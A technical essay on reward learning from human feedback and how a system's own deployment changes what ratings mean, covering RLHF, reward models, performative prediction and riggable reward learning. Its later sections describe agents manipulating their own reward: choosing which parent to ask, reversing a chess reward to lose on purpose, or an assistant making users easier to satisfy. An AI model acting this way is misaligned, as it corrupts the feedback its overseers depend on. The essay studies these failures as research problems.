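# Learning values from human feedback when deployment changes what the feedback means

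## How ratings and demonstrations become a reward

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements, for tasks where nobody can write the goal down as a formula. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), familiar from OpenAI's ChatGPT. People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This assumes that the meaning of a rating stays the same over time. A widely used system can change that meaning, because it alters what people read, receive and expect, and people judge an answer partly by what they expect. Researchers disagree about how a learner should respond when its own use has changed the feedback, and their disagreement depends on the details of how a method converts choices into numbers.

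*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. An engineer would have to define that reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition will often produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy people. But people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, or at least tell which of two attempts is better, so the paper proposes learning the reward from these judgements.

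RLHF plays a smaller part in training language models now than it did in 2023. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026) divides the later training of these models into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. RLHF dominates preference tuning, where it mainly adds style, along with other preferences that people find hard to quantify. Shifts in what feedback means are therefore mostly a problem for preference tuning, since widespread use of a system can change whether people find a reply tactful or long-winded but not whether a proof is valid.

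### From choices to scores

In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a ready formula.

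To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues borrowed a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each option has a hidden score r, and that chance enters into every choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Divide this by the probability of the opposite choice, take the logarithm, and a simpler statement comes out:

log ( P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) ) = r(A) − r(B)

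The left-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A to B. When the scores are equal, the log-odds are 0 and people split evenly. A gap of 1 means 73% choose A, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. In the Elo system for chess, the difference between two players' ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other.

The scores have no natural zero. Adding ten to all of them changes no predictions, because only differences enter the formula. A large gap between A and B means that people reliably choose A over B, which does not imply that A is much better. In an example from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator always values options of type A at 1. The same evaluator values options of type B at 10 on 40% of occasions, but overlooks their merit on the other 60% and values them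 at 0. B has the higher average value, at 4, but A gets the higher score because it wins 60% of the comparisons.

A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people would rate higher. For a language model, it takes in a prompt x and a response y and puts out a single number r(x, y). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes how this works at scale. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. For each comparison the training procedure computes a loss, a number that it then tries to make small:

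loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person made. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the average loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. In this sense, the fitted reward summarizes how often people chose each option.

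The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but a single reward score per response cannot show who preferred which response. Casper and colleagues criticize current techniques for treating such differences as noise, which lets the majority's preferences override the minority's. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had gone further and assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

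### From scores to behaviour

In the next step the reward model stands in for the people. The system's policy, meaning the rule by which it produces responses, goes through reinforcement learning to raise its average score. If that were all, things would go wrong quickly. A reward model is reliable only near the outputs it learned from, and as Casper and colleagues report, language models under unrestrained training often learn to output nonsense. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of

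r(x, y) − λ log ( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the plain reason for it: the penalty keeps the policy's output from straying far from the samples on which the reward model trained.

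The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and 73% of raters prefer A, which makes A's reward 1 higher than B's. With λ at 0.5, the trained policy writes A 88% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it writes A more than 99.99% of the time. A system used by millions of people could therefore show almost all of them A, even though more than a quarter of raters preferred B.

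The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of outputs that raters have already judged, but it does not protect against raters coming to judge those same outputs differently.

### Demonstrations

People also reveal what they want through their actions, and in inverse reinforcement learning a learner tries to infer the reward from those actions. To do this, it needs an assumption about how reward leads to action. If the learner assumed that people always choose what they value most, a single mistake would refute any hypothesis about their values. The standard assumption is therefore that the demonstrator is noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational", and chooses an option c from a set of options with probability proportional to exp(β r(c)). As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choices are completely random when β is zero, and the best option is always chosen in the limit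 as β goes to infinity.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies this formula to many kinds of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options. The set may be explicit, like two clips on a screen, or implicit, like all the routes a driver could have taken, so comparisons and demonstrations can be treated here as the same kind of evidence. When the set has only two options, the log-odds of choosing A are β(r(A) − r(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry model again when β equals 1.

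Inferring a reward from ratings or demonstrations is only as reliable as the assumed link between reward and behaviour. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if noisy rationality cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward when the reward is unknown. The noisy-rationality formula also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone judges an option against others that they have in mind but the learner has left out, the learner will misread their choices.

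*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the demonstrator knows from the outset what is good. Its demonstrator acts on an estimate of the reward that improves with experience. The total error up to time T grows more slowly than T, so the average error shrinks towards zero. But the estimate still converges to a single true reward function that stays fixed.

### The stationarity assumption

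All the methods so far assume stationarity, meaning that one reward function, and one rule linking it to people's choices, hold throughout the data and after deployment. This assumption is usually built into the problem set-up. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the common assumption that people's preferences arise from a single unobservable "ground-truth" reward function. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 articles and concluded that the field often relies on unsatisfactory simplifications about how stable, universal and objective human preferences are.

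The assumption that raters' standards stay fixed does almost no harm when the task is a backflip. The contractors finished within hours, and no backflipping robot was deployed in that time to change their idea of a backflip. (The 2017 paper does treat a changing reward as a concern, but the change is in the learner's estimate.) The assumption becomes a problem when feedback is collected for years from people who regularly encounter the system's outputs.

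Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. The basic equation in their survey makes feedback depend on the person, the example and random noise, with no term for time or circumstance. They object that human preferences depend on context and "evolve over time", and they class the difficulty of representing one person's values with a reward function as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They admit that this classification is marginal, since better modelling would help. Their appendix adds a variable to the equation for the context in which someone gives feedback. This feedback context comprises the standards, conventions and expectations against which people give a rating or a demonstration. The revised equation does not specify where the context comes from, including whether the system itself helped shape it.

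A deployment-induced shift is a change in feedback data caused by the use of the system that learns from that data. It can happen in three ways, and most of the later disagreements depend on the distinction between them.

Deployment can change which outputs people rate. If the way they rate any given output stays the same, this is covariate shift, which machine learning researchers have long dealt with. Casper and colleagues describe how the shift compounds in RLHF. When the reward model scores a feature too highly, the policy produces more of it, and the feature becomes very common in the feedback data. Features with scores that are too low disappear from the data, which removes the chance to correct the error. Casper and colleagues consider this problem tractable.

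Deployment can also change what people want, which changes the reward function itself. Someone who has worked with an assistant for a year may have come to care less about elegant prose and more about speed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this in which each assistant tracks its user's values, and its influence pulls the user back towards the values it has recorded.

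Finally, deployment can change what a given rating expresses. A person who calls an answer helpful applies a rating standard, meaning a threshold or a comparison class, and the same word or click carries different information under a different standard. Differences in standards between people are well documented. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined part of a widely used set of human comparisons and found that differing thresholds accounted for 37% of the disagreements between annotators, the largest share of any cause. In one case, a user new to a city asks how to meet people and gets two weak replies. A strict annotator calls both bad, while a more lenient one finds one of them slightly better. This shows that standards vary across people at one time, but it does not by itself show that anyone's standard changes when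 a product is released.

### The long apology

In a hypothetical example, a company trains an assistant to help people write personal messages. It asks raters which of two apologies they would rather receive from a friend who forgot their birthday. One is long and personal, and the other is two sentences. The raters choose the long one 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. They like it because length shows effort. A friend who writes four paragraphs has given up part of an evening to do so.

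The reward model learns a gap of 1 between the two texts, and the trained assistant almost always writes long apologies. The product succeeds, and soon everyone who forgets a birthday sends four warm paragraphs, which the recipients know took ten seconds to write. When the company shows the same two texts to raters again, they split 50–50, a log-odds of 0. The old reward model still predicts that 73% will prefer the long one. Its average loss was 0.58 on the original choices but is 0.81 on the new ones, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50%.

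Covariate shift cannot explain the result, because the two texts are word for word the same as before. (If the company had rated only what its assistant now produces, raters would have seen pairs of long apologies, and the short one would have dropped out of the data without anyone changing their view of it.) The remaining explanations are a change in what people want and a change in what their choice expresses. Suppose raters put a value of 2 on real effort. Before the launch, a long apology came from real effort 75% of the time and a short one 25% of the time, so the expected difference in value was 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1. If the assistant now writes everyone's letters, length has no bearing on effort and the difference falls to 0, although people care about effort exactly as much as before. Suppose instead that length still indicated effort as well as before, but people had stopped caring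 about effort. The value of 2 would fall to 0, and the difference would again be 0. Raters make the same choices in both cases, and one can prove in general that ratings alone do not distinguish them.

The assistant should still act differently depending on which story is true. An assistant that sends two sentences harms nobody if people have stopped caring. But if they still care, they have lost a way to show they took trouble over a friend, and a reward gap of zero doesn't reflect that loss.

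Demonstrations raise the same difficulty. In another constructed case, a learner records how often drivers on a main road let a waiting car out of a side street. They yield 88% of the time, a log-odds of 2, and the learner infers that they care a good deal about giving way. Then automated cars arrive, which wait without edging forward. Drivers yield to them less often and eventually lose the habit with everyone, so the rate falls to 73%, a log-odds of 1. The learner could conclude that drivers now care half as much about giving way. It could also leave the reward unchanged and halve β, since the formula contains only the product of β and the reward gap, which would mean that drivers have merely become less consistent. Or perhaps yielding used to be a courtesy between people, and driving past a machine is not discourteous, in which case the new records describe a different act. A learner with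 a good model of how the other cars behave could capture part of the change, because a driver who expects the other car to wait has less reason to brake. It is harder to model what yielding means to the people on the road.

Cases like these have led to four views of the problem. The first is that the shift makes the data stale, and the remedy is to collect fresh feedback and retrain for as long as the system is in use. The second is that the danger lies in the learner's influence over its own teachers, so the learning should be designed so that nothing the system does can alter the reward it learns. The third is that preferences will change with or without AI, and the question is which changes come about in a way that gives the new preferences authority. The fourth, which departs furthest from standard methods, is that social practice partly makes values what they are. For example, the practice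 of apologising helps to settle what counts as a sincere apology, a relation called constitutive dependence. On this view, a system that changes the practice also changes part of what it was meant to learn.

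## Keep collecting feedback and retraining

When the data changes, machine learning engineers usually retrain on newer data, whatever the cause. The strongest argument for doing the same with human feedback is that engineers don't need to know why people's ratings changed. In the apology example, the next reward model would learn a gap of 0, and the engineers wouldn't have to find out whether people stopped caring about effort or whether length stopped indicating it. They also wouldn't have to overrule people's current judgements in favour of older ones.

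Many problems in RLHF have nothing to do with changes in the raters, so we begin with raters who always judge the same text the same way.

### Raters who do not change

Suppose raters like an apology more as it grows to 100 words and less after that, but a reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The starting model writes apologies of 20 to 80 words, so the line that best fits their ratings slopes upwards. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy to write 150 words, and later 300. The predicted reward keeps rising while raters like the apologies less, which researchers call overoptimisation.

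Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to covariate shift. The reward model that best fits comparisons between the starting model's outputs is generally not the one that best fits comparisons between the current policy's outputs. More comparisons of the old outputs don't help, even in unlimited numbers, because no straight line fits the whole curve and the data only determine which part of it the line fits well. (A reward model flexible enough to match the raters exactly would escape the problem, given enough data.)

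Their correction reuses the old comparisons, but counts each one according to how likely the current policy is to produce that pair of responses:

weight = π(preferred) π(rejected) / ( π₀(preferred) π₀(rejected) )

Suppose the starting model π₀ writes long and short apologies equally often, and the current policy π writes long ones 88% of the time. A comparison of two long apologies then gets a weight of 3.1, a comparison of a long one with a short one gets 0.42, and a comparison of two short ones gets 0.06.

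The full ratio also includes, in both its numerator and denominator, the probability that a rater prefers the winning response. Ackermann and colleagues cancel this factor, which is correct as long as raters judge the pair as they did before. But in the apology example, the launch changed the long text's chance of winning from 73% to 50% and the short text's from 27% to 50%, so the weights would also have to be multiplied by 0.68 and 1.85 respectively. A company can't calculate these corrections from the old data, so it has to ask people again.

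The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Three stages of training, with the reward model reweighted between stages, raised this to 73.6%. A 6.9-billion-parameter model improved from 64.9% to 79.8%, though this was a single run. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, three or four percentage points.

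It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the reweighting, because the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, moving the reference point alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The experiments also flattened the weights by raising each to the power 0.001, so that a few enormous ones would not dominate the average. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014.

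Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a theoretical reason to want data from the current policy. The "reward shift" of their title is a mismatch between the data behind the reward model and the outputs it later has to score. The reward that people actually have in mind stays fixed throughout. They prove that

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training data)

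where C = √(1 + χ²), and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the training outputs. Two further terms in their full bound cover sampling error and the clipping of the KL penalty.

When the policy has moved from writing long apologies half the time to 88% of the time, C is 1.26. If the policy instead always gives a reply that the starting model gave once in 10,000 attempts, C is 100. A training error of 0.01 then gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because rewards in this theory run from 0 to 1. A change in the prompts can loosen the bound further, since the bound on C multiplies a factor for prompts by a factor for responses. Collecting comparisons close to what the current policy writes lowers C. The actual error may be much smaller than this upper limit, but the result supports collecting new feedback as the policy changes.

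Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this practice in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again using a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the large model labelled them, and a new, smaller reward model learned from the labels. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected up to that point gave by far the best results.

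Pooling comparisons from different dates works well when raters' preferences stay the same. If half of the apology comparisons came from before the launch and half from after, 61.5% of the pooled choices would favour the long text, and the reward model would learn a gap of 0.47, which doesn't match the raters' preferences at either date.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a move from training a reward model once, in isolation, to improving it together with the policy. But some of these methods produce their own training signal, so a reward model that is updated along with its policy can still miss changes in what people want.

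When fresh labels are too expensive, a developer can try to prepare for the change. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train a policy against the worst case among all data distributions within a chosen distance of the original one. This covers changes in people's preferences as well as in prompts, and in their experiments it beat non-robust methods on mixtures of preferences absent from the training data. But the developer has to choose the distance. For the two apologies, a KL distance just large enough to include raters who split 50–50 also includes raters who choose the long text 92% of the time, so the method guards against a shift in either direction without identifying which one occurred.

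### Learning from a model's own samples

New comparisons are usually between the current model's own outputs, and each new model often starts from the last. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loop can go wrong even when nobody's preferences change. The paper studies Identity Preference Optimization, which trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each update multiplies a response's probability under a reference model by exp(s × w), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The term w is the response's average win rate against the sampled responses, and s is the strength of the update. The reference can be the original model, the latest one, or a blend of the two.

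In the earlier example of two apologies, 73% of raters always prefer the long one, so its average win rate exceeds the short one's by 0.23, whatever the mix of samples. If s is 1 and the latest model always serves as the reference, the log-odds of writing the long apology grow by 0.23 per round. Starting from an even split, the model writes it 91% of the time after ten rounds and 99% after twenty, although no rater's preference has become stronger. Chen and colleagues prove that, with this kind of retraining, the top response eventually takes all the probability whenever preferences form a consistent order in which a wider gap in rank never means a narrower margin. Blending the original model into the reference stops the process partway. If the latest model has a weight of 0.9 in the blend, the long apology levels off at 91%.

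Preferences that run in a circle produce oscillation instead. Suppose a third of raters rank apologies as warm, funny, brief, another third as funny, brief, warm, and the rest as brief, warm, funny. Each rater is perfectly consistent, but two thirds of them prefer warm to funny, two thirds prefer funny to brief, and two thirds prefer brief to warm. A policy that mixes the three styles evenly would stay as it is if nothing disturbed it. After any small disturbance, it keeps swinging between styles whenever

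α² + c²s²q²/3 > 1

where α is the latest model's weight in the reference, q is the share of samples that come from the latest model, and c is the winning margin above one half, here 1/6. When α is 1, updates of any strength cause the swings, provided some of the samples come from the latest model. When α is 0.9 and all samples come from the latest model, s has to exceed about 4.5. Someone who saw only the successive versions of the product might well conclude that public taste was fickle.

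Chen and colleagues also ran the updates on preferences built from human scores in the public HelpSteer data set. Relying more on the latest model, or making stronger updates, increased oscillation in 118 cases with circular preferences and concentration in 4,924 cases with consistently ordered ones. The circular preferences are partly an artifact of the method, because the researchers picked a scoring attribute at random for each pair of responses, and any single attribute would have given a consistent ranking. Real raters do, however, weigh different attributes against each other.

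These results qualify the advice to collect data near the current policy. Comparisons of current outputs keep the reward model accurate on the kind of outputs it is scoring, but a loop that takes both its samples and its reference from the latest model can become unstable. Chen and colleagues prove that the updates converge to a single policy if they are gentle enough, draw enough samples from a fixed source, and stay anchored strongly enough to a fixed reference. A defender of retraining can accept all of this as engineering advice about how fast to retrain and what mix of data to use.

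### Raters who respond to the model

So far, feedback has changed only because the model's outputs changed. The theory of performative prediction allows the population itself to respond to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where saying a performative utterance, such as "I apologize for my actions", performs an action. A prediction can likewise change what it predicts. In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

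The central device is the distribution map, written D(θ), which assigns to each model θ the distribution of data that results from deploying it. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data produced by its own deployment would leave it unchanged. Formally, θ* is stable when θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ*). The data distribution stays fixed at D(θ*) while θ varies, so a stable model has the lowest average loss on the population it has produced. Another model might have a lower average loss on the population that it would produce.

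Retraining converges to a stable model under conditions that involve three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can respond. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart, as measured by the earth mover's distance (the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other).
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature of the loss. A loss with high γ has a sharp lowest point, which a small change in the data can't move far.
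- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. Suppose two models are a distance d apart and each is retrained on the data it produces. The two data sets differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest points then differ by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks towards zero and all starting points lead to the same model.

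Suppose people who have never used an assistant want one with warmth 1, and using an assistant with warmth t makes raters want 1 + e·t on average. Retraining fits this new average, so each round replaces a model of warmth t with one of warmth 1 + e·t.

| e | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | tends to 2 |
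| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | tends to 10 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | diverges |

If the loss is half the squared distance between t and what a rater wants, γ and β are both 1. If exposure also shifts every rater's wish by the same amount, the sensitivity is exactly e, and the theorem's condition becomes e < 1. When e is 0.5, each round halves the distance to the stable level. At 0.9, retraining still converges but takes 44 rounds to come within 1% of the stable level. At 1.2, there is a stable level at −5, but retraining moves away from it.

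A company could estimate e by dividing the latest change in what raters want by the previous change in warmth. In the top row, the change of 0.25 in round 3 follows a change of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. In practice, other influences on people's taste would make the estimate less accurate. We can't get a value from the experiments by Perdomo and colleagues, because they combine real credit records with simulated borrower responses.

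Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, which can be read as a backlash, a level of at least one half makes everyone want 0 and any lower level makes everyone want 1, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The theorem requires strongly convex losses, which large neural networks generally don't have, so it doesn't directly cover language models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that without strong convexity, or when the population responds strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find. The paper instead works with stable mixtures of several models.

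The theorem also assumes that the learner gets feedback from the whole population. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that get outcome data only for the people they accept. A bank, for example, learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. The paper shows that retraining on the observed cases alone can make the procedure go wrong and undermine the convergence guarantee. An assistant plausibly has a similar problem, since people who dislike its manner may stop using it, which removes their ratings from the data.

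The basic theory also assumes that the population reacts to each model as though it were the first, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. This assumption is harmless in the warmth example when e is below 1. If raters move only part of the way towards their new wish in each round, retraining reaches the same level more slowly. But when there are several possible outputs and habits build up, history can determine the outcome.

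*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a case mathematically. In each round, a model offers users several outputs, and users choose between them according to the noisy-rationality formula. The next model trains on their choices, and their preferences then drift towards the average of the new model's outputs. If training uses only these choices, any one output can become a permanent end state, where it is all the model produces and all users want. An output with a large enough head start becomes that end state, whether or not people would have chosen it under other circumstances.

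If a large enough share of the training mixture is fixed reference data, the system has only one end state, which it reaches from any starting point. Wei and colleagues rely on an upper bound on the sensitivity of the retraining step. This bound exceeds 6 however weakly users discriminate, so it can guarantee a single end state only if reference data makes up more than five sixths of the mixture. The true threshold could be much lower. Whatever the threshold, whoever picks the reference data strongly influences where users' preferences end up, and Wei and colleagues present this as a way to steer the system towards diversity. Retraining on fresh feedback alone doesn't provide this control, because the feedback comes from users whom earlier models have already influenced.

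### Stable models and optimal models

The warmth example is special in that its stable level is also optimal when e is below 1. At that level, the model exactly matches the raters' average wish, and the only remaining loss comes from differences between raters, which the model can't affect.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model can differ from the model with the lowest performative risk. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the probability of heads is ½ + θX. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the toss. The loss is the squared error. A stable model has to predict the probability that results from its own prediction, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The model with the lowest performative risk has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

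With μ and ε both at 0.2 and X at +1, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal model still has a lower average squared error, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the coin were a rater, the optimal model would push the rater towards more predictable opinions. An advocate of retraining can reasonably prefer the stable model, because its predictions match the opinions people actually hold.

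When the population responds only weakly, the choice between a stable model and an optimal one hardly matters, because Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. With a stronger response, retraining can converge to the worst available model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where the convergence theorem still holds, and that the gap in performative risk between the stable and optimal models can be arbitrarily large.

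A constructed example shows how repeated retraining can leave users worse off. Suppose an assistant criticises users' drafts to a degree t. The criticism causes ½t² of discomfort and brings a benefit of z·t, where z is how well users have learned to use criticism. They learn by receiving it, so z settles at 0.6t. For a given z, the best degree of criticism is t = z, so retraining from t = 1 gives 0.6, then 0.36, and tends to 0. But once z has settled, discomfort minus benefit is ½t² − 0.6t², which is −0.1 at t = 1 and 0 at t = 0, so users were better off at t = 1. Each round of retraining chose the best degree of criticism for users at the time, but the reduction made later users less able to benefit from criticism.

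Retraining would take the same steps if the loss were ½(t − z)², as in the warmth example. The two losses differ only by ½z², which doesn't depend on t once the data are collected. But under the warmth loss, t = 0 is the best level. The sequence of retrained models is therefore the same whether it leads to the best outcome or the worst. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, likewise prove that naive retraining can be suboptimal even for simple shifts, and argue that the name "performatively stable" can mislead.

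### What a stable reward model leaves out

The main objection to relying on retraining is that it can converge on a bad result. Convergence means that the raters and the model have stopped changing each other. In the warmth example with e at 0.9, the assistant ends up ten times as warm as people without exposure would want. The raters are content at that point, and the loss is as low as it would be at any other stable level. Someone who thinks the original wish deserves some weight can express this in the theory only by writing it into the loss.

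The objection is more serious in the apology example, where the theory takes the meaning of the label as given. The distribution map can describe any change in how often people choose the long text. But the loss compares the reward model's prediction with the choice, and a choice counts the same whatever the rater meant by it. If the retrained assistant writes long and short apologies equally often for everyone, raters still can't infer effort from length, they still split evenly, and the reward gap stays at 0. The reward model is stable and predicts the choices as well as any model could.

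All of this holds whether people have stopped caring about effort or have only lost a way to show it. Performative optimality does not help either, because it uses the same loss on the same choices. If anything, it would favour a world in which raters agree, because their choices would then be easier to predict.

Defenders of retraining can reasonably reply that a reward model nobody updates is wrong about the apology raters under either explanation, while a stable model is at least right about people's present choices. A company can also realistically find and check a stable model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) calls stability a meaningful target for systems whose deployment shapes their later training data, partly because repeated retraining can reach it without an explicit model of how people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that one can certify a stable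 model by retraining it on its own data, whereas certifying an optimal one requires comparing it with every alternative on the data each would produce. A retraining step also takes the raters' response as given, so it does not itself reward changing them, although a policy that interacts with people over a long time might have other incentives to do so.

The defenders can also say that the theory leaves the choice of data and loss function open, so the label need not be a click. The company could ask recipients whether they believe the sender put effort into the message and, if not, whether they mind. It could add the feedback context to each data point, or measure whether friendships recover after an apology. If people still care about effort, this data would show the loss that the 50–50 split hides, and the company could retrain in response.

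This reply seems right, and it answers the charge that retraining must ignore meaning, but it depends on someone knowing what to ask. That is easy in the apology example, which stipulates that effort is what people valued. A company that didn't know why its raters liked long apologies would see its reward model stabilize and would find nothing in the comparisons to suggest asking about effort.

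## Deny the learner influence over its feedback

A system that deals with the same people for months may gain from changing them. Suppose an assistant's reward is the satisfaction its users report at the end of the year. The assistant can then raise its reward either by serving users better or by making them easier to satisfy. On the second view, designers should prevent the learner from influencing its own feedback.

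### When learning is really choosing

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The complete record of actions and observations is a history h. A reward function R gives each complete history a number, and a learning process ρ is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the candidate reward functions:

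P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's actions are part of h, so they can affect which reward function it learns. The observations depend on the environment μ, and the agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in.

In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. How much the child can influence the result depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

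| Child's belief about the parents' answers | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |

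A learning process is unriggable if the reward function, averaged over possible histories, is the same whatever policy the agent adopts. If a child knows that its parents would recommend different careers, the process is riggable, because the child can determine the recommendation by choosing which parent to ask.

Uninfluenceable learning is reward learning whose result depends only on facts about the environment that the learner's actions cannot alter. Formally, each environment fixes the probability of each reward function, and the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

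P(R | h, ρ) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

When the parents always agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the equation can't hold. In one of the four environments, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career. This environment is still possible after that answer, so banking must be the right career in it. By the same reasoning, if the child hears "doctor" from the father, medicine must be the right career in this environment, so the right career there depends on whom the child asks.

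An agent can exploit this even though it can't change the average. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. White and black are still each favoured half the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

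Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The equivalence is algebraic, and the reward functions it requires can be strange. For example, when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the environment where both say banker is assigned one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which isn't what either parent meant.

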